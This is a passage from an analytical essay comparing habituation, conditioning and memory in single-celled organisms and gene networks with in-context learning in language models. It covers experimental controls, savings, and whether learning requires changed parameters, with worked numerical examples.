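- Random words in place of the instructions lowered accuracy at first, but the gap largely closed with many examples. The models could therefore get what they needed from the examples.
- Changing the order of the same examples made little difference, so recency is not a likely explanation for the main results.
- Examples with only negative labels gave GPT-4o a higher average accuracy than the other altered sets, and it matched or beat the original examples. These prompts could show what a negative case looks like, but they offered no contrast with a positive one.

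The result for negative labels could come from the same behaviour as Liu's finding that identical labels ruin accuracy, although the two seem to conflict. Liu counted only the cases where the repeated label was wrong, while de Wynter's test sets also included cases where it was right. A model that always gave the repeated label would score 0 per cent on Liu's measure and about 50 per cent on de Wynter's, and many of de Wynter's averages are close to 50 per cent.

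In one set of prompts, de Wynter randomized both the labels in the examples and the correct answers in the test, so no model could do better than chance, whether or not it used the pairing. Telling association from mere exposure requires random labels in the examples but correct ones in the test, as in the experiments by Min and colleagues.

De Wynter concludes that in-context adaptation is learning in the mathematical sense but is not robust. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, most steeply when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. This conclusion is reasonable for the four models tested, which are now several generations old. The study excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, which de Wynter expected to do better.

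The high scores on pattern matching are hard to attribute to exposure alone, but the averages combine the effects of association, format, prior knowledge and guessing. Reversing the labels in the examples while keeping the test answers unchanged would separate the effect of association from the rest.

### Conditioning tasks without an unpaired group

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks as classical conditioning. In a typical task, the model works as a software assistant, and a particular tool or file type leads to failure over four turns. After two turns about something else, the tool or file type comes up again. The model succeeds if its first action is to avoid it or take some other precaution.

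Of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 69.7 per cent. GPT-5 scored 64 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41.7 per cent, while five doctoral students got everything right. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

The main text of Qin and colleagues' paper describes no unpaired control for the conditioning tasks. They recorded only what a model did after the pairings. For priming, they did use matched controls, giving the same creative task after either an evocative passage or a technical one. They left non-associative learning out of the benchmark because they considered it less relevant to AI agents, although it is the main rival explanation for a response that looks conditioned.

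Suppose a tool called FastSync fails four times and the model later chooses another tool. The model may have associated FastSync with failure, or four errors may have made it more cautious about every tool. An unpaired version of the prompt would contain the same four errors and mention FastSync just as often, but the errors would occur with other tools. If the model avoided FastSync equally often in both versions, the pairing would not explain its choice.

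A version with no errors would control for prior knowledge. Some tasks involve insecure protocols or forbidden directories, which a model might avoid anyway. This baseline matters because models may have been likely to make the preferred choice before any conditioning, which could help explain why the benchmark's average was 75 per cent on tasks that required a preference and 17.6 per cent on tasks that required holding back a usual response.

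Low scores are easier to interpret. Models avoided jargon in only 4 per cent of the relevant tests, so the pairings rarely produced the intended behaviour there. But these scores can't establish the "unconscious" adaptation that Qin and colleagues set out to measure, because the earlier failures are still in the context window and a model can attend to them like any other text.

### Which effects depend on the pairing

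An effect passes the control if it depends on which input went with which label, and fails if it appears without that pairing.

| Effect in the prompt | Relevant comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar labels improve accuracy | Correct and random labels | Mostly fails in the models of 2022, because prior knowledge supplies the link |
| The model follows reversed labels | Correct and reversed labels | Passes where answers shift with the reversal, even if they don't fully reverse |
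| The model follows arbitrary labels | Labels exchanged, or one remark replaced | Passes, most clearly in Gao and Gao's experiments |
| Earlier words become more probable | One unpaired word and no word | Fails, since exposure is enough |
| The model answers with nonsense labels | Nonsense labels assigned at random | Fails for a link with the input, untested for a link with the position |
| Accuracy rises over many examples | Random or reversed examples with unchanged test answers | Untested in de Wynter's study |
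| The model avoids a tool after failures | The same failures with other tools | Untested in ImplicitMemBench |

The evidence for arbitrary labels is better controlled than any of the single-cell experiments. Gao and Gao could change one pairing and keep every label in place, while Hennessey and colleagues had to compare different groups of Paramecium or alternate two vibrations. The result applies to the pairing of inputs and labels, not to everything called in-context learning. A model that answers correctly after a few familiar examples may not have formed a new association.

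## How long the change lasts and whether relearning is faster

In Gao and Gao's experiments, a model picked up a link between "foo" and one kind of remark from a few examples, but it would lose the link as soon as the examples were deleted. That change may be too brief to count as learning under Gershman and colleagues' definition, which requires a persistent change. Biologists have tested persistence by measuring how long a changed response lasts. They have also waited for the old response to return, then repeated the training to see whether the organism changes faster than it did the first time.

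Psychologists call faster relearning "savings". Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885, after finding that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recite them.

### Retention and lifespan

Human short-term memory lasts from seconds to minutes and long-term memory from hours to decades, according to *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour. Neither range is very useful for setting the minimum time a change must last to count as learning in a cell that may divide within an hour.

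Gelber's Paramecium cells still approached the bare wire three hours after training, and in later experiments the effect lasted up to 12 hours. She acknowledged that three hours was short by the standards of animal studies. But 12 hours is arguably a long time for a cell that can reproduce twice in that time.

She also found that performance sometimes improved for a while after training before it declined, which psychologists call reminiscence. A memory that simply fades would not explain the improvement, but leftover bacteria might, if they multiplied for a few hours before the cells ate them.

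Which of two memories lasts longer can depend on whether we count hours or generations. The American Society for Microbiology's *Do Microbes Have Memory?* describes an "iron memory" that affects how readily bacteria swarm across a surface. Mother cells pass it on for up to four generations. If a generation takes 30 to 60 minutes, four generations last two to four hours. Iron memory therefore lasts fewer hours than Gelber's effect but more generations.

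The longest retention in a slime mould comes from a 2019 experiment by Boussard, Dussutour and colleagues. They trained slime moulds for six days to tolerate salt, then let them dry out into a dormant crust. When the researchers revived them a month later, the slime moulds still tolerated salt. By contrast, active slime moulds that had habituated to quinine avoided it again after two days without it.

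Very little happens during dormancy, so a month of it is not equivalent to a month of active life. The slime moulds had absorbed salt during training and kept it while dormant, and untrained ones that the researchers forced to absorb salt for two hours became tolerant too. The tolerance may therefore have lasted a month only because the salt stayed in the slime moulds.

Slime moulds can fuse, which makes it harder to judge how long a learned change lasts relative to lifespan. In 2016 Vogel and Dussutour let untrained slime moulds fuse with salt-trained ones and later separated them. Untrained slime moulds that had been fused for three hours ignored salt, but those fused for one hour did not. The change can therefore outlast contact with the trained individual, and a fused slime mould has no single age against which to compare the change's duration.

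Duration alone can't identify learning in any case. A scar lasts longer than most memories.

### Spaced and massed training

Trials with long gaps between them (spaced training) usually produce longer retention than the same trials close together (massed training). Gelber's Paramecium showed this effect, responding three hours after spaced training but not after massed training. Gershman and colleagues point out that bees and people show it too.

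The result is some evidence against the leftover-food explanation, which does not obviously predict a difference if both groups had the same number of baited dips. However, spaced training takes longer, so any leftover bacteria have more time to multiply.

Kukushkin and colleagues (2024) found a spacing effect in two lines of human non-nerve cells. They engineered the cells to produce a short-lived, light-emitting protein whenever CREB, a protein involved in long-term memory in animals, switched on its gene. "Training" consisted of pulses of chemicals that activate the signalling pathways leading to CREB. Four spaced pulses made the cells glow more strongly and for longer than one massed pulse. The difference disappeared when the researchers blocked either CREB or ERK, an enzyme that also helps form memories in animals.

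Something as simple as a signalling step that saturates could produce this spacing effect. Once the step is fully active, the rest of a long pulse adds little, whereas a gap lets the step reset before the next pulse. The glow is only a stand-in for memory, and it did not benefit the cells. A spacing effect, like a declining response in habituation, is therefore consistent with learning, but much simpler processes can also produce it.

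### Faster relearning with one memory or two

In habituation, savings appear as potentiation, meaning that the response declines faster in a second series of stimuli than in the first. Incomplete recovery from the first series can look the same, as it did in the leaky memory described earlier.

*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of potentiation. In the weak form, responses in the second series are lower than those to the same-numbered stimuli in the first. In the strong form, responses start at the same level in both series but fall faster in the second.

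Their argument for the distinction is mathematical. Suppose that the response y depends only on the stimulus u and one memory x, and that each value of y corresponds to a single value of x. Anyone who knows y can then work out x, and x determines what happens next. The rate of decline is therefore a fixed function of the current response and the stimulus:

dy/dt = F(y, u)

A plot of this rate against y is called a phase portrait. With a single memory, both series must follow the same curve, and incomplete recovery only makes the second series start further along it. If the two series follow different curves, something else must have changed. Ramdas and colleagues call this a second-order memory, z. It need not affect the response directly, but it alters how quickly the response changes:

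dy/dt = F(y, z, u)

The earlier worked example shows the difference. In each period, x lost a fifth of its value and a pulse added 0.5 to it. The response was 1/(1 + x). Suppose a second-order memory left over from the first series makes each pulse add 0.8 instead.

| Series | First response | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Second series, x partly drained | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
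| Second series, x fully drained | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Second series, x fully drained but z still present | 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The second row shows weak potentiation, which disappears in the third row once recovery is complete. Only the last row shows savings in Ebbinghaus's sense, because the system still changes faster after the old response has fully returned.

### Sixty taps, a rest and sixty more

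Ramdas and colleagues looked for the strong form by tapping dishes of 20 to 30 Stentor from below. Each cell received 60 taps, a rest and 60 more taps. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours, which made 12 conditions. The researchers recorded whether each cell contracted after each tap. With 100 cells per condition and 120 taps per cell, this gave 144,000 observations. They included only cells that stayed anchored throughout.

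They fitted a falling curve to each cell's record in each series, with separate parameters for the starting response, the final response, the steepness of the drop and the number of taps needed to get halfway down. Because the halfway point is measured from each series' own starting level, incomplete recovery is less likely to be mistaken for faster learning. In the worked example with one partly drained memory, the response takes four pulses to halve in the first series and five in the second, so by this measure the system is slightly slower the second time.

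With taps one minute apart and an hour's rest between series, the response of Stentor cells typically took about 11 taps to fall halfway in the first series and 36 per cent fewer in the second. Individual cells varied a great deal, and some took longer the second time. The phase portraits of the two series differed in all 12 conditions, and the gain in speed shrank towards zero as the rest grew longer.

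In the one-hour conditions, the starting response had returned to 70 per cent of its original level after taps one minute apart, 47 per cent after taps two minutes apart, and 33 per cent after taps three minutes apart.

The slower recovery after widely spaced taps is independent evidence for more than one memory, because a single leaky memory recovers sooner after widely spaced stimuli. The cause could be the duration of the training instead of its frequency, since sixty taps at three-minute intervals take three times as long as sixty at one-minute intervals, but neither explanation fits a single leaky memory.

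Recovery and savings were also almost uncorrelated across cells (−0.07). If incomplete recovery had produced the apparent savings, the cells that recovered least should have shown the largest savings.

Another correlation is less convincing. Cells that habituated slowly in the first series tended to speed up more in the second, which Ramdas and colleagues take as a sign that the first memory primes the second. But they measured speeding up by dividing the number of taps needed to habituate in the second series by the number needed in the first. A cell that happened to be slow the first time would therefore seem to speed up even if nothing had changed.

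### The reviewers' doubts

One of the preprint's two eLife reviewers, whose group had also observed potentiation in Stentor, had long suspected that it was just incomplete recovery. The raw habituation curves at first seemed to confirm this. The phase portraits changed the reviewer's mind, because incomplete recovery should have made the two curves overlap, and they did not.

The same reviewer asked why the phase portrait for taps two minutes apart and a one-hour rest had such an odd shape. Ramdas and colleagues replied that the fitted curve for the second series was less steep than the others and so had no S-shape. This explains the odd shape but also shows that the portraits depend on the type of curve the researchers chose to fit. The other reviewer found the analysis of potentiation hard to follow. In response to the reviews, Ramdas and colleagues promised to leave the question of how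 potentiation decays more open.

The phase-portrait argument also has an acknowledged weakness, which is that it fails if the response stays the same over a range of values of x. Suppose the response in the worked example is 1/(1 + x¹⁰), which stays near 1 until x approaches 1 and then drops sharply. After ten silent periods, x is 0.27 and the response is back to 1.00, so recovery looks complete. But the response now falls below half at the third pulse instead of the fourth. A single memory can therefore look like strong potentiation if part of it remains below the threshold at which it affects the response.

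This matters for Stentor because individual cells habituated abruptly when taps came one minute apart. At longer intervals the drop was more gradual, but the portraits still differed. Together with the recovery data, that difference makes two memories the better explanation. Ramdas and colleagues suggest testing this directly by interrupting the taps, using some disturbance to bring the response back to its original level, and then resuming the taps. If a second-order memory is still active, the cells should habituate faster than they did at the start.

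### Bacteria with a history of changing food

Past experience can also speed up an adjustment other than habituation. In a study published in PRX Life in May 2026, Kratz, Wang and colleagues followed individual *E. coli* bacteria as the food around them alternated between rich and poor. They trapped single cells in tiny chambers under a microscope, according to Sheedy's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*, a report for Carnegie Mellon University. Cells that had lived through fast cycles adjusted their growth more quickly than cells that had lived through slow ones.

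The researchers explain this with a "power-law" memory, in which the influence of the past fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For example, an influence that falls as 1/(1 + t), where t is the time in hours, is 0.50 after one hour, similar to the 0.37 for one that falls exponentially as e^(−t). After ten hours, the first is still 0.09, while the second is about 0.00005.

In their model, the memory comes from ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins. Some ribosomes adjust to a change of food almost at once and others take much longer. Even if each group's memory fades exponentially, the combined memory of many groups fading at different rates can follow something close to a power law. The model also predicted that cells that adjust faster grow more slowly, and the researchers confirmed this with pulses of food.

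However, cells given identical food may still differ. A bacterium from a fast cycle may never have fully adjusted to poor food, so it has less to change when rich food returns. That would resemble incomplete recovery in Stentor. An experimenter could check for this by comparing cells that have different histories but are growing at the same rate when the food changes. The ribosome model has many memories that fade at different speeds, so it predicts that such cells could still differ.

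In an earlier experiment, Lambert and Kussell (2014, *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*) switched *E. coli* between glucose and lactose. Cells that had recently used lactose still contained the proteins for it, so they resumed growth much sooner when lactose returned. The benefit was greatest when cycles lasted one to ten generations. If a cell stops making a stable protein, each division halves the amount per cell, so about a thousandth is left after ten divisions.

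Accounts of the 2026 study differ in how strongly they state its findings. The headline of the university's report says that bacteria can learn, while the abstract of the preprint, *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments*, refers to "learning-like behavior". The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026) goes furthest, claiming that *E. coli* "store memory the same way AI models do".

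The abstract makes a narrower comparison. It connects the researchers' model of the cell's chemistry to descriptions of recurrent neural networks and identifies a minimal network that could adapt and learn. A recurrent network carries a hidden state h from one step to the next, which *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) writes as

hₖ = f(WₓXₖ + Wₕhₖ₋₁ + b)

Here X is the current input, Wₓ and Wₕ are weights, b is a constant and f is a nonlinear function. A cell's ribosomes resemble h because they combine the present input with traces of earlier inputs. But two systems can follow similar equations and store their memories in quite different materials. Most language models are also not recurrent networks. A transformer has no single running state like h, so the *E. coli* study provides little evidence about in-context adaptation in these models.

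### Clearing the context

Within one context, a model's adaptation can last as long as the examples remain available, although other text may weaken it. Waiting between examples can't produce a spacing effect, because a pause doesn't change the cache. An experimenter could still test for one by putting other text between the examples.

Once someone clears the context, nothing is left. The probability of an answer y depends only on the text c and the weights θ, which can be written p(y | c; θ). If the experimenter gives the same examples again, c and θ are the same as before, and so is every probability. Suppose a model needs eight examples to give the correct arbitrary label 90 per cent of the time. After clearing, it needs eight again. The savings score is the proportion of examples saved:

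(n₁ − n₂) / n₁ = (8 − 8) / 8 = 0

Savings, meaning how much faster relearning is than first learning, are about 0.36 for Stentor after an hour's rest and zero for a language model once its context is cleared. The zero needs no experiment because the model's weights haven't changed, although random token sampling or small rounding differences can make two runs look different. Notes that a chatbot has saved don't count as savings, because they are part of the new context.

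Clearing the context removes everything at once, whether it held one example or a thousand, while an organism forgets gradually and at a rate that depends on its training. Clearing is more like replacing a trained Stentor with an untrained but otherwise identical cell. The second cell's performance wouldn't show whether the first had learned. Similarly, the zero score shows that the weights retained nothing from the conversation, but not whether the model and its context together had learned something during it.

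One could argue, then, that the right unit is a single conversation and that the adaptation lasts throughout it, but this is weaker than the similar argument about Paramecium's lifespan. Biologists can measure how long a Paramecium lives without deciding anything about memory. A conversation ends when someone clears the text that holds the adaptation, so a change that depends on that text will almost automatically last for the whole conversation.

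If an engineer saves a model's cache and loads it a month later, the model continues as if nothing had happened, much as the dormant slime mould kept its tolerance of salt. Both cases show that the stored material is stable, but they provide little evidence about whether the original change was learning.

### Relearning within one context

Savings (faster relearning) are possible in principle if the context is never cleared. An experimenter could teach a model to label complaints "bar", give it reversed examples until it no longer prefers that label, and then teach the original labels again. The first examples would still be in the cache, even though the model's answers no longer showed their effect.

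But perfect retention does not guarantee faster relearning. A learner that gives every example equal weight might estimate the probability of "bar" as (b + 1)/(b + f + 2), where b and f count the complaints labelled "bar" and "foo". It reaches 90 per cent after eight "bar" examples, and eight "foo" examples then bring it back to 50 per cent. To reach 90 per cent again, it needs 72 more "bar" examples, because the "foo" examples still carry full weight. A learner that favoured recent examples would need fewer.

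A transformer need not behave like this learner, since attention can favour some examples over others. The test would have to start from the same probability in both rounds, for the same reason that Ramdas and colleagues compared Stentor at the same level of response. It would also need control prompts in which irrelevant text of the same length replaces the first round. If the model relearned faster than it learned with the control prompts, it would show a kind of savings, though clearing the context would still remove them.

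### Cells that recover within minutes

A cell with short-lived habituation may do no better than a frozen model on these tests. Researchers have reported habituation in how bacteria steer towards food, and it can wear off within minutes. If it depends on a single memory that fades, the cell's savings score will be zero once that memory has faded, as it is for a frozen model whose context has been cleared.

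The cell loses its memory through its own chemistry, without anyone deleting it. This difference in how the change ends doesn't make the cell's change more persistent. A biologist who accepts habituation that lasts for minutes as learning can't reject a model's adaptation just because it disappears at the end of a long conversation.

Stentor does better than a model whose context has been cleared because it still habituates faster for a while after much of its original response has returned. This advantage had shrunk considerably after five hours of rest, and after a long enough rest, Stentor would presumably need as many taps to habituate as it did the first time. If savings are a condition for learning, an experimenter therefore has to specify how long after training to test for them.

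## Whether learning needs changed parameters or only changed state

Clearing the context leaves no savings because the weights have not changed. A common objection is that the model learned nothing even while the examples were in the context, because its weights were frozen. In machine learning, learning from data has traditionally meant updating weights, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning without training*.

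The objection depends on the general premise that learning requires a change in a system's parameters, not just its state. If this is true of language models, it should be true of cells too.

### Fixed rules in models of cells

In the leaky-memory model of habituation, only the memory x changes, while the constants that govern how it fills and drains stay the same. Smart and colleagues write habituating systems in general this way:

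dx/dt = f(x, u) and y = g(x, u)

The functions f and g are the rule and never change. The state x holds everything the system retains about earlier stimuli u. Smart and colleagues use this form for fruit flies, cultured cells, Stentor and an electrical circuit, and they call habituation a basic form of learning. If learning requires changed parameters, then nothing in these models learns.

This does not prove that a real cell's constants stay fixed, because the modellers chose equations with a fixed rule. Modellers can always make that choice, because if a parameter turns out to change, they can write an equation for how it changes and treat the parameter as another state variable.

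The second-order memory z is an example, because it raised the amount that each pulse added to x. This is a change of parameter if x is considered alone, but x and z together are two states that follow one fixed rule.

The same is true of training a neural network. In its simplest form, each step of training changes a weight w like this:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the network's error and η is the learning rate, which is constant. During training, the weights are the state and η is a parameter. The weights become parameters only when training stops and people start using the model.

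The premise that learning requires changed parameters is incomplete until someone specifies which process the parameters belong to. Modellers usually treat a quantity as a parameter if it barely changes during the event they want to explain. By that convention, the premise means that learning requires a change in something that changes slowly.

### What changes inside Stentor

Until recently, x in Stentor was only a mathematical variable. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) looked for the physical change it represents.

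They first blocked the production of new proteins with two drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin. Such drugs tend to impair learning and memory in animals, but the treated Stentor cells habituated faster and stayed habituated for longer. Wallace Marshall, the senior researcher, said in an account from his university, UCSF, that biologists had long thought "forming a memory meant making a molecule, and forgetting meant losing it".

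In *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, Marshall describes a model that could explain the result. In this model, touch receptors move quickly between the cell's surface and its interior, while the cell slowly breaks down old receptors and makes new ones. Suppose a cell has 100 working receptors, and ignore the quick return to the surface. Every minute the cell makes 5 new receptors and loses 5 per cent of those it has, so the number stays at 100. Now add a tap every minute that disables a fifth of the working receptors.

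| Time | Working receptors, normal cell | Working receptors, no new protein |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first tap | 100 | 100 |
| After five taps | 41 | 25 |
| After ten taps | 26 | 6 |
| After a further 30 minutes without taps | 84 | 1 |

Without new receptors, the response falls faster and does not recover. In Marshall's fuller model, some receptors could still return from the cell's interior, so blocking protein production would delay recovery but might not prevent it.

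Rajan and colleagues concluded that Stentor needs new protein to recover its response. They call this recovery "forgetting" and also, in the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, "response recovery". The second term is safer, because the savings in Stentor suggest that some memory remains after the response returns.

They then searched for proteins and genes whose levels changed as cells habituated and recovered. The candidates included proteins that bind calcium, enzymes that remove phosphate groups from proteins, and relatives of CaMKII. CaMKII is a calcium-activated enzyme that adds phosphate groups and helps adjust the strength of synapses in animals.

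Several experiments supported a role for this kind of signalling. Cells habituated better with more calcium in the surrounding water and worse with drugs that block the enzymes that add or remove phosphate. One drug, KN-93, reduced both the speed and the extent of habituation. Cycloheximide and puromycin may have poisoned the cells, making them contract less for reasons unrelated to memory. This is less of a concern for KN-93, because cells treated with it kept contracting when untreated cells had largely stopped.

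The evidence for CaMKII is less direct. KN-93 also blocks a class of calcium channels, so its effect does not show which target matters. When the researchers reduced the amount of one calcium-binding protein, habituation became faster. A simple account in which more calcium signalling always means more habituation would need an extra assumption to explain this, perhaps that the protein normally limits the calcium available for signalling. UCSF describes calcium flowing into the cell and triggering CaMKII to tag proteins, which is more definite than this evidence allows, although it also says that scientists are still trying to understand how the cell stores what it has learned.

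If the receptor model is right, habituation is better described as a change in state than a change in parameters. The taps alter the number of working receptors and the cell's own chemistry restores it, while the rates of production and breakdown stay the same. Cycloheximide changes a parameter, cutting production in the example from 5 receptors a minute to none, but an undrugged cell habituates without that change.

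The number of working receptors in a Stentor is a state that changes slowly. A contraction takes a fraction of a second, and during that time the number is effectively a constant that determines how the cell reacts. The strength of a synapse also depends partly on the number and sensitivity of its receptors, and people who model brains usually represent that strength as a weight. If a strengthened synapse is a changed parameter, a Stentor with disabled receptors seems to have one too.

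Rajan and colleagues also found that cells can stay habituated after they divide. A change of state could explain this. If 60 of a cell's 100 receptors are disabled and the cell splits evenly, each daughter gets about 30 disabled receptors out of 50, the same proportion. The effect would fade as the daughters made new receptors. Similarly, copying a language model's key-value cache lets two separate conversations continue from the same examples.

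### Associations in networks with fixed connections

Michael Levin's group has argued that even learning an association, which is more complex than habituation, can require only a change of state, without new or stronger connections. Their argument rests on simulated gene networks, in which the products of some genes switch other genes on or off. Their early simulations allowed each gene only two settings, on and off. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) used 35 published models of interacting genes, proteins and other molecules, with continuous levels, and kept all the connections fixed.

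In each network, they assigned one molecule as the unconditioned stimulus (US), one as the conditioned stimulus (CS) and one as the response. They tried every possible assignment, which for a network of ten molecules means 10 × 9 × 8 = 720. They kept those in which the US at least doubled or halved the level of the response molecule and the CS did not. Then they stimulated the US and CS together, usually by holding each at 100 times its normal maximum or a hundredth of its normal minimum. They counted an associative memory if the CS alone then changed the response.

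Some kind of memory appeared in 31 of the 35 networks, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four molecules. But this figure covers five kinds of memory, the simplest of which is a response that stays changed after the unconditioned stimulus stops. Memory was generally rarer in 500 random networks of similar size and layout.

The memories varied in how long they lasted. Of 30 networks with the simplest kind of memory, 12 lost more than half of their memories over long delays, and eight lost all of them. Every network also lost both associations when Biswas and colleagues trained it on one and then a second.

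Biswas and colleagues suggest that feedback loops may explain the simpler memories. Imagine a molecule L that promotes its own production, so that it can stay at either a low or a high level. It starts low, and the CS affects the response only when L is high. Here are three ways in which L might switch:

- In network A, L goes high only if the US and CS arrive together.
- In network B, the US alone is enough.
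- In network C, L goes high once the network has received both stimuli, however far apart.

After joint stimulation, L is high in all three networks and the CS alone now triggers the response, so all three pass the test for associative memory. But the change depends on the pairing only in network A. Network B has been sensitized. Biswas and colleagues have a separate test that would detect this, in which they stimulate the US alone and then try the CS. Detecting network C would require an unpaired control like the one used in experiments on Paramecium, but they do not describe one.

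Network A shows that a system can store an association without changing any parameter. This follows from the logic of a switch and needs no simulation. The simulations are weak evidence that real cells contain networks like A. The models ran in isolation from the rest of the cell, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge, and a stimulus 100 times the normal level may be far stronger than any a cell encounters. With weaker stimulation, at 10 or 50 times the normal level, the number of memories stayed the same in only about half of the models, although few lost any.

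The comparison with random networks is also confounded, because the random networks all used one type of equation for gene regulation, while the published models included protein networks with other chemistry. The difference in memory could come from the equations rather than from evolution.

Biswas and colleagues also reported habituation in all 27 of the networks they could test for it. In their illustrated example, however, the stimulus molecule never returned to its original level, so later stimulation was weaker and produced a smaller response. Without recovery, this example does not meet even Smart and colleagues' two basic conditions.

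A later simulation study, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, reports that suitable further stimuli can erase a network's memories while leaving its connections in place. In the example above, this would mean pushing L back to its low level.

Other modellers call the same sort of change a change in parameters. In *Trainable computation in many-to-many molecular networks*, a network learns associations by adjusting the levels of "hidden" molecules, which serve as "training parameters analogous to weights". Those levels are concentrations, like L, so a chemist would call them state, though someone interested only in how the network turns inputs into outputs would call them parameters.

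### Rewriting the context as a change in weights

Dherin and colleagues proved that, for any context, some change to a transformer's weights would have the same effect on its output as the context does.

After attention has combined information from earlier tokens, each layer of a transformer passes the result through a small feedforward network. The first step in that network is to multiply the result by a fixed table of weights, W. Take the last token in the text, which Dherin and colleagues call the query. Let a be its attention output when it stands alone, and a + d its attention output when the context comes before it. With the context, the feedforward network begins by calculating

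W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

Now remove the context, so that the attention output is just a, and look for a change M in the weights that gives the same result:

(W + M)a = Wa + Wd

This requires Ma = Wd. One solution is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² = aᵀa is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying M by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa)/‖a‖², which equals Wd. The solution exists as long as a is not zero. The rest of the feedforward network then receives the same numbers, so it produces the same output.

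Other choices of M would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It is also simple, because every row is a multiple of aᵀ.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), a is (1, 1) and d is (2, 0). With the context, the attention output is (3, 1), and multiplying it by W gives

(2×3 + 0×1, 1×3 + 1×1) = (6, 4)

Without the context, Wd is (4, 2) and ‖a‖² is 2, so M has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). The changed weights W + M have the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). Multiplying a = (1, 1) by them gives

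(4×1 + 2×1, 2×1 + 2×1) = (6, 4)

Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, and accounting for this takes a second change, to a constant that the feedforward network adds at the end. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version in a ten-layer transformer trained to predict the values of simple linear functions from examples. The outputs with the context differed from those with the changed weights by only about one part in a million. This confirms the algebra, but the outputs would have matched whether or not the model had learned anything.

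### A different change for every query

The equivalence is too weak to show that the weights change, so it does not defeat the objection on its own terms. The main reason is that M depends on the query as well as the context.

Take a second query whose attention output without the context is (1, −1), and suppose that the context again adds (2, 0). The correct result is W times (3, −1), which is (6, 2). But if we keep the M from the first query, the changed weights turn (1, −1) into (2, 0), the same result as the original weights. For this query, the formula gives a different M, with the rows (2, −2) and (1, −1).

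A single matrix, with rows (4, 0) and (2, 0), happens to work for both of these queries. It fails for a third query, (0, 1), again with the same d, because it adds (0, 0) when it should add (4, 2). In general, no fixed change in the weights can exactly reproduce the effect of the context.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and every layer. Each position needs its own change to the weights. If the result is taken literally, a model that reads a thousand tokens would have a thousand different sets of weights in each layer at once.

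Dherin and colleagues call the updates "implicit" because they belong to a calculation that the hardware never performs. The computer doesn't store any of the updates, and the original weight matrix W stays in memory throughout.

The same algebra works for things that nobody would credit with learning. Suppose a kitchen scale shows 2 units per kilogram. It shows 2 with one kilogram of sugar on it, and 6 when two kilograms of flour are added. A scale with a weaker spring, which showed 6 units per kilogram, would show 6 for the sugar alone. The first scale's spring is the same as before, and the effect disappears when someone removes the flour, even though we could say that the flour implicitly changed the spring. Dherin and colleagues' result likewise holds for any text, including text that makes the model's answers worse, and for an untrained transformer with random weights.

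They also show that, as the context grows, the successive changes in the weights take the form of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. But they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way. If a weight w goes up by g, we can define an "error" equal to −gw/η, where η is the learning rate, and a step of gradient descent on that error raises w by exactly g. Because the error can be different at every step, the gradient descent form is not evidence that the model is training itself.

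Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit weight changes with those from real training on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the model's errors at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that the context had a similar effect to training, though only for a small model and linear functions.

The other result concerns linear attention, a simplified form without the exponential. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers, x₁ with y₁, x₂ with y₂ and so on, and the task is to predict y for a new x. Linear attention can compare the new x with each earlier one and add up the corresponding y values:

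η(x₁x)y₁ + η(x₂x)y₂ + … = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) × x

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the part before the final x is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2. For a new x of 3, the prediction is 6, which fits the pattern. One step of gradient descent on the same pairs, starting from a weight of zero, also gives a weight of 2. Dherin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for suitably chosen weights.

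Here the context reduces to something like a weight. The number 2 does not depend on the query, so a program could store it and delete the pairs. It is a state because it changes as more pairs arrive, but it multiplies every new x as a weight would. Most language models use the exponential, which prevents this separation from the query, so the result shows that attention can work this way but not that it does in a given chatbot.

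### What is left of the objection

A defender of the objection could stop insisting on changed parameters and argue that a frozen model doesn't change at all, but only receives a longer input. On this view, a Stentor has to retain some trace of earlier taps because the taps are over, whereas the model can still use the earlier text, and that text and the weights fully determine what the cache contains.

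This objection has some force, but a similar one applies to the leaky memory. Anyone who knows its constants, its starting value and the history of stimulation can calculate x, so x contains nothing new either. x is a memory because it lets the system respond to past stimuli without receiving them again. The cache does the same for the model, which continues as before if an engineer deletes the text and keeps the cache. The cache is an unusually detailed memory that grows with every token, while x compresses the whole past into one number.

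The cache also meets the slowness criterion, at least relative to the production of a single token, because the stored keys and values stay constant for every later token. The cache is state over the course of a conversation, as the weights are over a training run. The objection requires a change in the weights, the slowest of these levels. Habituation in Stentor doesn't reach the slowest level in the cell either, since nothing suggests that tapping alters its genes.

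Dherin and colleagues tried to turn a context into a lasting change in the weights. They calculated the exact M for each of up to 100 sample queries, then found the single fixed matrix closest to all of these values of M, which they call a "thought patch". In a single-layer transformer trained on linear functions, the patch worked better on new queries as they used more samples.

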